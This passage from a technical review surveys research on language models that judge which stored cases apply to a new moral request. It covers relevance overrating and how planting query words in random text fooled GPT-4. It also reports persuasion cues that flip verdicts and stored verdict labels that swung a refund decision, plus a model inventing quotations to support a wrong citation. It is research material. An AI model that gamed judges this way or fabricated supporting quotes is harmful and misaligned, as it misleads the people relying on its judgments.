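It is therefore safer to use factors to add cases to the shortlist than to remove them. A system can run both a factor search and a full-text search and shortlist every case that either one finds. It can also count a factor as a match when the text doesn't show whether it is present. Both measures lengthen the shortlist.

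## Language models as judges of whether a stored case applies

After the search, a relevance judge decides which cases on the shortlist apply. A language model in this role reads the new case next to one stored case and answers yes or no, or grades the stored case on a scale, often from 0 to 3. It can also compare two stored cases and pick the one more relevant to the new case. Unlike an embedding search, it reads both texts together, and people recognise far analogies easily when they can do the same. But its answers depend on how the instructions define "relevant".

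### Three meanings of "relevant"

A stored case can share the new case's topic, be useful to read before deciding the new case, or be decided by the same reasons. The table applies these three tests to the running example, including H, the stored refusal to someone curious about a hospitalised neighbour's income.

| New prompt | Stored case | Same topic? | Useful to read? | Same reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
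| N (broken leg, private life) | S | Yes | Yes, as a contrast | No |
| N | H | No | Yes | Mostly |
| F (coma, unpaid rent) | S | No | Yes | Nearly |
| F | H | Yes | Yes, as a contrast | No |

A judge asked whether S concerns a similar situation to N should answer yes. A judge asked whether S would help someone think about N should also answer yes, because the contrast between dementia and a broken leg shows what N lacks. The judge should answer no only if asked whether the reasons for helping in S also hold in N. With either of the first two questions, a system that adopts the most common verdict among the accepted cases would count the "help" verdict from S towards N, even though the judge had answered correctly. The instructions in case law grounding, which asked for "some similarities", can lead to this result.

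In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) had models grade passages on a standard scale from search research. A passage gets 3 if it contains the exact answer to the query, 2 if it contains an unclear or buried answer, 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer the query, and 0 if it is unrelated. By convention, 2 and 3 count as relevant. The scale suits factual questions, but a stored case about one person doesn't contain the answer to a question about someone else's mother. Read literally, the scale gives S a 1 for N and at most a 1 for F, so using it for moral cases requires new definitions.

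Telling a language model what counts as relevant changes its judgments. People who judge search results for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, traditionally see the query, a description of what the searcher wants, and a narrative that often says which documents to accept and which to reject. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, found that language models given only the query accepted many more documents and agreed less with people. Adding a description and narrative written by another model improved agreement, even when these differed considerably from the human versions.

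For S, a narrative might read: "This case applies only if the owner of the material cannot act and the purpose is to meet the owner's own obligation." This narrative would exclude N and include F. Like a list of factors, it would also settle most of the moral question before the judge read anything.

### Overrating and shared words

Researchers often check model judges by testing whether their labels rank search systems in the same order as human labels do. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews several studies in which the rankings were much the same even though the labels for individual query-document pairs differed. Errors can average out over thousands of pairs, but not when a system decides one prompt from a few stored cases. The relevant measure for such a system is therefore how well the judge agrees with human labels on individual pairs.

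When language models judge one pair at a time, they usually err by accepting too much. Alaofi and colleagues had nine models from 2023 and 2024 label about 4,200 passages, 33% of which human judges had already labelled relevant. The five strongest models labelled between 31% and 84% relevant, depending on the model and the prompt. Their "not relevant" labels matched the human judges' labels 82 to 98% of the time, but their "relevant" labels matched only 39 to 69% of the time. Part of this gap arises because most of the passages were irrelevant. Most shortlists of stored cases will also contain mostly irrelevant cases, so a "no" will usually be more trustworthy than a "yes".

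The wrongly accepted passages often contained the query's words. To test whether those words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues inserted the query at a random point in strings of 100 random words. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these nonsense texts perfectly relevant. Inserting queries into real but irrelevant passages raised the grades more often, though GPT-4 mostly gave these passages only a 1 ("related"), which doesn't count as relevant. GPT-4o was much less affected. The usual check, overall agreement with people, would not have revealed the weakness, because the plainest prompt had done well on it.

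#### Which scales inflate most

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, compared the three answer formats using four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A passage is overrated if the model's label is higher than the human one. The researchers showed each model every pair in both orders, and a model contradicts itself if it chooses a different passage when the order changes. These are the results on the 2019 test set.

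| Model | Overrated, yes or no | Overrated, 0 to 3 | Contradictory choices between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 38% | 62% | 44% |
| Llama | 19% | 50% | 32% |
| Mistral | 22% | 54% | 36% |
| Qwen | 21% | 47% | 45% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that models may be better suited to the coarser yes-or-no task. The table's comparison is not straightforward, however, because a four-point scale offers more ways to be slightly too generous. When they converted the grades to yes or no at the usual threshold of 2, the models overrated less than when answering yes or no directly. For stored cases, it may therefore be safer to ask for grades and accept only high ones, although a high threshold will also reject some good precedents.

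When a model made the same choice regardless of which option came first, it was right 85 to 93% of the time. Comparing pairs could therefore help to rank a shortlist. It can't show that the whole shortlist is worthless, because the model has to choose one case from each pair even when both are bad.

The models' confidence did not help identify errors. In the yes-or-no format, every model gave its answer a probability above 95% on average, whether the answer was right or wrong. A system that referred only uncertain matches to people would have referred almost no matches.

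#### Length and copied text

Yu and colleagues also had another model rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Switching between active and passive voice hardly changed the grades. Shortening a passage consistently lowered its grade, while lengthening it tended to raise the grades of poor passages and sometimes lowered those of good ones. If this carries over, a long stored case could score higher than a one-sentence case like S just because it is longer. The effect may be weaker in stronger models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) measured the preference for longer answers in fifteen judges of answer quality and found the frontier models close to neutral.

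A further experiment tested whether the models responded to shared words or to meaning by adding one of three sentences to the start of an irrelevant passage. For the query "do goldfish grow", the first sentence answered it without using its words ("These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size…"), the second used "goldfish" and "grow" but wasn't about fish, and the third was the query itself. Adding the query led Gemma to rate most of the irrelevant passages perfectly relevant, but had little effect on Mistral and Qwen. Passages that began with the answer in unfamiliar words usually scored only a 1 or a 2.

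A grade of 2 is arguably correct for an answer buried in an irrelevant passage, but a grade of 1 is not. The 1 is also the more worrying error for far analogies, because S is related to F roughly as the cyprinids are to the goldfish. A judge that underrates meaning expressed in unfamiliar words could reject S even after a search had found it.

#### A study that found little effect of shared words

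Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, concluded instead that false positives are not strongly associated with query terms. They took whole Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked highly but that were irrelevant. For each article, they compared the probability of relevance that Llama-3.1-8B assigned with the article's BM25 score, which measures shared words. The rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.28 on two sets of queries, where 0 means no association and 1 means the same order.

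The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Several differences between the studies would weaken the correlation:

- Search systems had already ranked all these articles highly, so most of them probably shared many words with the query. Within such a group, small differences in overlap can't explain much.
- Llama accepted about 70% of the irrelevant articles, which leaves limited variation to explain.
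- Saha and colleagues gave their models a description and narrative with each query, while Alaofi and colleagues had none to give. As the experiments by Keller and colleagues show, these make a judge less generous.
- Copying a whole query into a text is a much stronger intervention than a natural difference in vocabulary.

Even in the data from Alaofi and colleagues, the differences in word overlap in ordinary text were modest. For the small Llama model they tested, wrongly accepted passages contained 76% of the query's words on average, and correctly rejected ones contained 68%. One would expect a gap of that size to produce a weak correlation. So shared words can badly mislead some judges when somebody plants them, but they explain only a small part of the errors in ordinary text.

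Some judges err towards rejection. In the study of Wikipedia articles, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected 78 to 83% of the highly ranked irrelevant articles but accepted only 57 to 72% of the relevant ones. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, found both kinds of error in the same models, concentrated in certain kinds of query. For the query "nonconformity in earth science", models confused the geological term with social dissent. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, they rejected passages on breathing devices that people counted as relevant under Medicare's rules. The second error is like rejecting F because a coma isn't dementia.

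Some newer models still overrate relevance. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on Brazilian documents, GPT-5-mini scored documents noticeably higher than people did, while DeepSeek-3.2 had the smallest bias of the models tested. Changing the prompting technique moved the average error by at most 0.02 points. Together with the results on narratives, this suggests that telling a judge what counts as relevant matters more than refining how it answers.

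### Judging which differences matter

None of these studies tests whether a model can recognize that the same reasons decide two cases. The closest test that does is in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, which uses the factors and hierarchy of the legal teaching program CATO. Each item pairs a new case with a precedent, and each case is a list of four factors. The models do three tasks of increasing difficulty, each with 253 items.

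1. **Spot the distinctions.** A distinction is a difference that weakens the analogy. Either the precedent has a factor for the winning side that the new case lacks, or the new case has a factor for the losing side that the precedent lacks.
2. **Analyse the role of one distinction.** Someone attacking the analogy can emphasise the distinction if it leaves a broader concern without support in one of the cases. Someone defending the analogy can downplay it if another factor supports the same concern.
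3. **Find all the significant distinctions.** A distinction is significant if people can emphasise it but can't downplay it.

Applying the first task to moral cases yields one distinction between S and F, the missing family tie, and four between S and N. N lacks the incapacity and the bill, the mother in N could be asked, and the purpose is curiosity.

The second task shows why the family tie matters less than the bill. The tie supports the conclusion that the asker may act for this person, but in F the neighbour's coma supports the same conclusion, so a defender of the analogy can downplay the difference. In N, nothing replaces the bill as a reason to open the mother's email. The missing bill is therefore a significant distinction, and it is enough to show that the verdict on S shouldn't carry over to N.

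The hierarchy also marks each link as strong or weak, and a factor with a strong link blocks an opposing factor with a weak one. Suppose a family tie supports the right to act only weakly, while the mother's ability to answer for herself counts strongly against that right. The tie then can't make up for the fact that she isn't incapacitated in N.

| Model | Spot distinctions | Analyse one | Find all significant ones |
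|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

In the third task, one wrong entry makes the whole answer wrong, but this strict scoring explains only part of the drop in accuracy. If GPT-5 judged each distinction correctly 92% of the time, independently, it would get all four right about 72% of the time and all eight right about 52% of the time. Its actual score was 23%. The items for the third task may have been harder, or the model may make more mistakes when it has to trace several factors through the hierarchy at once. In one example, gpt-oss-120b overlooked a factor that supported the same issue by another route, and so reported a difference as significant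 when an opponent could have downplayed it.

The title refers to the finding that most models reasoned for longer on the items they got wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and used slightly fewer on its wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. Difficult items would produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so the pattern doesn't show that long reasoning does harm. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3 is better evidence, and it showed that reasoning helped greatly. The model that did best on the third task also used the most tokens.

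The models received coded factors, a diagram of the hierarchy and the rules to apply, with no prose to interpret, so the test measures whether they can carry out a fixed procedure. An ordinary program computed all the correct answers, so a system whose cases already have factor codes should leave this step to a program and use the language model to read the text. The scores also come from 2025 models, several generations behind the current ones, and likely understate what a judge could do today.

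Caputo hopes that models could analyse what connects past cases more objectively than people, because their analysis wouldn't be aimed at particular political outcomes. But a judge can make the mistakes on these items without any such motive, because overlooking one supporting fact can be enough to misjudge a distinction.

### The right topic without the right support

The best evidence on newer models reading real text comes from legal citations. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave fourteen configurations of recent models a passage from a court opinion or brief and the text it cited, and asked whether the cited text supported the passage's claim. Some citations were genuine. In others, Verma had substituted an unrelated case, a different case cited in the same document, or a different page of the same case. The wrong page usually concerns the same dispute, and often the same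 statute or doctrine, but doesn't support the claim.

Almost no model accepted an unrelated case put in place of the original. The table shows how three of the newest models did on the harder substitutions in court opinions. The last two columns give their results after Verma told them to check that the page itself supports the claim, and not to accept the page just because its topic matches.

| Model | Caught: other case from the same document | Caught: wrong page | Genuine citations rejected | Caught: wrong page, stricter prompt | Genuine citations rejected, stricter prompt |
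|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

The true detection rates may be somewhat higher. Legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the intended labels 84 to 88% of the time, and some of the substituted pages may support the claim by chance.

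In one example, the claim was that courts must read statements in context, but the substituted page described competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the page and reported that it "explicitly says" something about context, which it doesn't. In about two thirds of the GPT-5 errors that Verma examined, the explanation attributed words to the page that weren't there. A judge that accepted S for N might likewise write that "in both cases the mother cannot manage her affairs".

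Asking the judge to quote the deciding facts from both cases would make such errors easier to catch, because a program can check whether the quoted words occur in the text. But an accurate quotation can still be irrelevant. When Saha and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini highlight the relevant parts of relevant articles, people had also marked, on average, only about 62% of the text it highlighted, even with the most favourable set of examples.

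The stricter prompt made the models reject more citations, including good ones. Suppose a shortlist of stored cases contained two real precedents and thirteen near disanalogies. If GPT-5.4 had the same error rates on these as on court opinions, it would accept an average of about 1.7 precedents and 5.2 disanalogies with the original prompt, and 1.6 and 3.5 with the stricter one. The share of accepted cases that apply would rise from about a quarter to a third, so most accepted cases would still be wrong.

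That estimate is crude, because moral cases are much shorter than judicial opinions and their deciding facts may be easier to find. Some near disanalogies may be harder, however. Verma ran a small preliminary test with precedents that later courts had distinguished or criticised, and the results suggest that these are even harder for models to reject than a wrong page. A model judging whether S applies to N has to distinguish S in the same way.

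### Choosing apt precedents in Korean law

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests 13 models on four tasks from the work of Korean courts. In the precedent task, a model reads a statement of facts and a proposed set of relevant cases, then answers yes or no to whether the set is right. This was the hardest of the four tasks, with a mean F1 score of 0.534 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers that are found.) GPT-5.4 did best, with 78% accuracy, counting an item as correct only if the model got every rewording or repetition of it right.

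Models had the most trouble with sets that left out an important precedent. On those items the mean F1 was 0.293 and the mean accuracy about 33%, although always giving the more common answer would have scored 76%. The models must therefore have leaned towards the wrong answer, presumably by approving incomplete sets. They were better at noticing invented precedents.

*TriBench-Ko* describes the task as telling leading authorities from superficially similar cases. But its wrong candidates are cases that an annotator identified as unrelated and three attorneys then checked for plausibility, so they are probably easier to reject than a near disanalogy like S for N. The part on omissions rests on only ten source items, which produced fifty yes-or-no judgements. The prompt demanded a one-word answer, with a limit of 64 tokens, so the models had little chance to do the written reasoning that made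 such a difference to Qwen3. The scores therefore show how models do when they must answer at once, and a judge with time to compare the cases might do much better.

### What a judge can repair

A careful judge can remove S from the shortlist for N because it has both descriptions, which include the difference between dementia and a broken leg, and it can be instructed to look for differences of that kind. A better judge does this more reliably.

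But a judge can't accept S for F if the search doesn't find it. Suppose a search finds S for one in three prompts like F, and the judge accepts S 87% of the time when the search finds it. About 29% of those prompts then get S as their precedent. A perfect judge would raise that only to 33%, while a search that found S twice as often would raise it to 58% with the same judge.

A judge that rejects every case can still help by describing what a suitable one would contain, such as "an owner who cannot act and a payment that is due", so that the system can search again with that description. To do this, the judge must recognize that something is missing, which the models in *TriBench-Ko* seldom did. This is easier when the judge is explicitly instructed to decide whether any of the cases applies, and when the system can act on the answer "none".

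## Whether models notice the details that decide a moral case

A relevance judge that rejects S for N has noticed that a broken leg isn't dementia. A judge that accepts S for F has looked past the change from a mother to a neighbour and from email to papers. Researchers usually test these two abilities separately. Invariance means giving the same answer when a change to a case makes no moral difference. Sensitivity means giving a different answer when the change does make one. (Some of the studies below use "moral sensitivity" more broadly, for the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation.)

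A model can easily pass a test that measures only invariance by answering "help" to every prompt. It is perfectly invariant because its verdict stays the same when someone adds a sentence about the weather to S. But it has zero sensitivity, since it gives the same verdict when someone replaces the dementia with a broken leg and the bill with curiosity.

Suppose a model ignores the text and answers "help" with probability *q* and "refuse" otherwise. Whatever changes between two versions of a case, its verdicts agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)² and differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). These probabilities add up to 1. So when there are two possible verdicts, evaluators should add the share of irrelevant changes after which a model keeps its verdict to the share of decisive changes after which it switches. If the total is 1 or less, the model may be ignoring the case.

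In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models on ethics. Twenty-eight measured whether a model judged similar scenarios or repeated questions consistently. Only 23 looked at whether models could tell which facts of a case matter. Nearly all the papers used scenarios that already highlight those facts, whereas in real requests the deciding fact is often buried among other details.

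### Irrelevant details and lists of features

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested invariance with noisier cases. Its collection, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 stories of about 100 words each, which GPT-5.4 wrote around a moral tension. In one, the Patel family meets every New Year to share out the care of its ageing members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, and feels that the ritual pushes the same women into unpaid work. Her father says the ritual teaches younger members their duties.

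The researchers added five kinds of noise. Three were short anecdotes (unpleasant, neutral or pleasant) from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), placed before the story. The fourth was irrelevant detail within the story, and the fifth was an unrelated earlier conversation with a chatbot. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, listed every morally relevant feature they could find, three times for each version.

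In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise, noise significantly changed the number of features the model listed. To check whether the content had also changed, Kilov and colleagues computed an embedding of each feature, found its closest counterpart in the other version's list, and averaged the cosine similarities. The eight models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated stories, which the researchers used as a floor, scored only 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. A far smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored near the floor in several conditions, which shows that the measure can detect a failure.

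Kilov and colleagues conclude that noise affects how finely a model divides up the moral content more than it affects the content itself. That is plausible, but their measure could easily miss the loss of a detail that decides the case. Suppose a list has ten features that each find a match at 0.87. If the noisy version's list omits one, and the best remaining match for it scores 0.61, the average falls only to 0.844, and the scores of individual stories vary by about that much anyway. The floor is also easy to reach, because two lists about the Patels will both mention care and tradition whatever else they omit. And embeddings often place a statement close to its opposite, so "she can manage her affairs" could count as a good match for "she can't".

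The researchers acknowledge that the changes in number might reflect moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect. They also warn that a model producing generic lists would score as perfectly invariant without being sensitive to anything, and they recommend occasionally checking the lists' quality.

Some evidence suggests that models follow a template when they reason about moral dilemmas. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' explanations by stage of moral reasoning, a scale from developmental psychology. Across six dilemmas, the average grade ranged only from 5.28 for a stolen-food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem, whereas people tend to reason at different stages on different dilemmas. But a stage describes a type of reasoning, so a model could notice every fact in each dilemma and still get the same grade on all of them.

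Testing invariance also requires someone to decide which details are irrelevant. The noisy version of the Patel story adds that Anika works as a nurse. Two experts who checked 30 of the altered stories agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. But her father might reasonably say that a nurse is the best person to look after her relatives, and Anika might reply that she already spends all day caring for people. A model that added her job to its list would score slightly lower on invariance, even though it might be right to include it.

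### Rewritten dilemmas and verdicts

Verdicts can be much less stable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum that Chen and Zhang had used. Gemini 2.5 Flash altered each post in eleven ways that were meant to preserve the underlying conflict:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one.
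- Two changes of viewpoint retold the story without the forum's jargon, either in the first person or in the third, about "the main person".
- Six persuasion cues added a short remark, for instance that most people thought the narrator had overreacted.

Four models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. They could also decline to give a verdict. A verdict counts as flipped if it differs from the one the model gave most often in three runs on the original post. The last column shows how often those three runs were not unanimous.

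| Model | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Persuasion | Original runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the surface flips to the models' ordinary inconsistency, since the overall rates in the second and last columns are similar. But the last column overstates how many flips inconsistency alone would produce. It counts a post if any of three runs differed, whereas a single new run would differ from the majority only about a third to two thirds as often. Surface edits therefore probably did change some verdicts, though not many.

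Retelling a post in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and verdicts moved from blaming one party towards blaming everyone or no one. This shift may be partly reasonable, because a first-person post is one side's account of a quarrel, which a reader might sensibly discount, while a third-person version looks like a neutral report. The researchers also adapted the models' instructions to each format, which may have caused some of the flips.

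Instructions also affect the verdicts models give. On a sample of 100 original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. With no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed, but that figure is less reliable because another model had to sort free-form replies into the five categories, and two people who sorted a sample of such replies agreed on only 66%. Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed their verdicts 19.4% of the time in the instruction experiment.

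The persuasion cues are harder to interpret because some of them are relevant evidence, such as a narrator's admission of having reacted this way before. Others add almost no evidence. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post instead ended with him asserting that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him.

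### How features can stay the same while the verdict changes

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Irrelevant details had small effects in both. Among changes to the posts themselves, changing the viewpoint affected verdicts most, and Kilov and colleagues didn't try that. They also used models that were about a year newer.

A model's verdict depends on how heavily it weighs the features of a case, as well as on which ones it finds. Suppose a model finds reasons for helping with a total weight of 1.0 and a privacy concern with a weight of 0.9, so it helps. If a colder tone in the prompt raises the weight of privacy by 15%, to about 1.04, the model refuses, even though it would list the same features. If the privacy concern had started at 0.3, the same increase would not have changed the verdict.

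If this explanation is right, flips should be most common in close cases, and they were. Verdicts flipped 54.0% of the time when a model had originally blamed no one and 50.6% when it had blamed everyone, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other party. Elsewhere, van Nuenen and Sachdeva put the rate for "no one" at 30.2%, but that verdict still flipped most often. Models also flipped more often on posts where their verdicts had already varied between identical runs.

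This is a reason to use a language model to identify the features of a new prompt, and to use people's verdicts on stored cases to decide how much each feature matters. The method works only if the model identifies the feature that decides the case, and an invariance test can't show that it does.

### Familiar cases with one decisive change

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) directly tested sensitivity to small wording changes that alter meaning in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 one-sentence descriptions of behaviour from earlier psychology studies and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each. People and models rated the original or reworded behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The table gives average ratings before and after the change.

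| Behaviour | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon | Running on the course to win it | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

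Over all 30 items, people's average ratings shifted by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Ratings from Llama 3.1, a larger open model, shifted by 1.18. The instructions stated that odd words were intentional, so the models should not have treated the changes as typing errors.

Each pair is a small example of a near disanalogy. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original wording but only 0.53 on the reworded items, so testing the originals alone would have missed the problem.

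In 2025, Mount Sinai reported on a study by Shelly Soffer and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* that found the same kind of error in medical ethics. The researchers altered well-known puzzles and dilemmas and gave them to several commercial models. In one puzzle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is his mother, which many people fail to consider. The researchers changed the puzzle to state outright that the boy's father was the surgeon, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

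They also altered a standard ethical dilemma in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered case, the parents had already consented, so there was no conflict, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. The equivalent mistake here would be for a model to read N and explain how to act for a mother who can't manage her affairs.

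Models newer than those in both studies still make this error. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine recent models on riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed, so that the plain answer was correct. The models looked for a trick in 82.7% of trials with the genuine riddles and in 49.7% of trials with the altered ones. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes a similar effect in medical questions that depart from the textbook pattern.

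Riddles differ from moral cases in that their form invites a search for tricks. But if memorisation causes the error, it should be worst for famous dilemmas such as the refused transfusion, and milder for ordinary requests like S that no textbook discusses. A test built from well-known dilemmas could then overestimate a model's ability on the originals and underestimate it on the altered versions.

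#### Models that respond, but to different things from people

Models do respond to some changes in a case. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models short dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as smuggling an illegal medicine. They made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, described the victim's suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a family member. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

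People changed their answers about as much as models did, but in response to different details. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, replacing a stranger with a relative had the largest effect (12.2 points) and spelling out the benefits had the smallest (8.3), whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether it would change its answers in the same cases they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, matched people's verdict category on half the original dilemmas, but when a relative replaced the stranger, the correlation between its shifts and theirs across scenarios was only 0.09.

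It is debatable whether these shifts are correct responses to morally relevant details or errors caused by irrelevant ones. A vivid description of suffering might reveal how much is at stake, or it might only make the same stakes feel larger. People who think morality requires impartiality would count any response to the family tie as an error. The same disagreement arises over whether a neighbour may step in as readily as a son or daughter.

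The people who give the verdicts on stored cases can settle such questions. Each case could have one variant that they consider equivalent and one that reverses their verdict. For S, the first variant might change the bill to a gas bill, and the second might make the mother well. A matcher should accept S as a match for the first variant and reject it for the second.

### Moral content, any norm, or the word "morally"?

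A system might also compare cases by which components they activate inside a language model. Researchers have located components that seem to handle morality, and two cases that activate the same ones might be alike in a morally relevant way. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) investigates what such components respond to.

The usual way to find these components is to have a model complete a sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A component that affects the answer might respond to the moral content, to judgements of conduct by any standard, or just to the word "morally". To separate these possibilities, Liga and colleagues used 227 pairs of short phrases that five annotators had checked. In the moral pairs, one phrase described morally better conduct, such as comforting a crying child rather than mocking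 one. Other pairs differed in manners (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), prudence, taste or use of evidence. A third group contained only descriptions, such as a harvest after steady rain or after a drought. Fourteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters completed every phrase both with and without "morally".

The researchers first looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each model, they had picked out ten heads that strongly affected moral answers. They ran the model on the worse phrase of a new pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how much the answer changed.

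The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the effect in moral pairs as in pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. So the heads that had seemed specific to morality also contribute to judgements about bad manners and poor planning. Without "morally", they were equally involved when something good or bad simply happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

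Liga and colleagues also examined features from sparse autoencoders, the method used in the search for legal factors. The supposedly moral features responded mostly to the cue word "morally". Descriptive phrases ending in "is morally", including the one about the harvest, activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without "morally", moral phrases activated them only 1 to 33% as strongly as before.

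A system that added "is morally" to every case before comparing these features would therefore treat nearly all cases as alike. The autoencoders also reconstructed each phrase fairly well but captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, which is a problem for detecting near disanalogies. With the cue word, 13 of the 14 captured essentially none of that difference. The attention heads would be a poor basis for matching too, since they mainly contribute to whether the model rates something as good or bad. S might match F on that basis, but it might also match any other acceptable request.

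The models represent which kind of standard applies. When they completed "is a matter of" after each phrase, their preferred standard agreed with the annotators' 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their internal states also distinguished pairs that differed only in who would bear the consequences, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt or one's own. A classifier trained on those states picked out the moral version 90% of the time.

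As with the probes for legal factors, a model may contain this information but make little use of it. Removing the moral direction from the internal state weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. A matcher could still use this information, but "moral" is far too broad a category, since it would cover S, N and F. The seatbelt result is more promising because it concerns who bears the consequences, a specific fact that can decide a case.

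An internal signal for incapacity would need to pass three tests before it could be used to match cases. It should differ between S and a copy in which only the mother's capacity has changed, and it should be the same for the dementia in S and the coma in F. It should also remain when any word that labels the question as moral is removed from the prompt. Liga and colleagues tested short phrases on fairly small models, so a larger model given a full request might do better on these tests.

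## What a badly matched case does to the verdict

If a relevance judge wrongly accepts S for N, the harm depends on how the system uses S. Case law grounding counts the verdicts on accepted cases, so S adds a full vote for "help". Other designs give a language model the retrieved cases alongside the written rules, and the model decides. The model can disregard a case that doesn't fit, but in October 2026 Yao and colleagues measured how much the retrieved cases still affect its verdict. Their experiment concerns refunds and claims under written policies, not moral dilemmas, but it is the only study covered here that separates the effect of a stored verdict from the effect of the facts stored with it.

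### Changing the verdicts and the facts separately

In one request, a customer asks the online games shop Steam to refund a survival game. The customer bought it nine days ago and has played for three hours, but an update has removed the online co-op mode that the shop advertised. The policy, a paraphrase of Steam's own, guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours. Other requests go to a discretionary review.

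The model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also receives three past cases with the same complaint about the co-op mode. One customer wants a refund for in-game currency, another has a cheating ban in that game, and the third bought the game 200 days ago and has played for 120 hours. Yao and colleagues ran each condition six times.

| Past cases shown | Approvals |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 |
| Three cases marked DENY | 0 of 6 |
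| The same cases marked APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| The same cases with no verdict | 0 of 6 |

The condition with no approvals and the condition with six differ by only three lines of text. When the past cases were marked APPROVE, DeepSeek explained that the complaint was valid "as in similar past cases". But the policy expressly rules out refunds for that kind of in-game purchase and for accounts with such a ban. Both past cases are near disanalogies to the request, and DeepSeek used their false verdicts as support.

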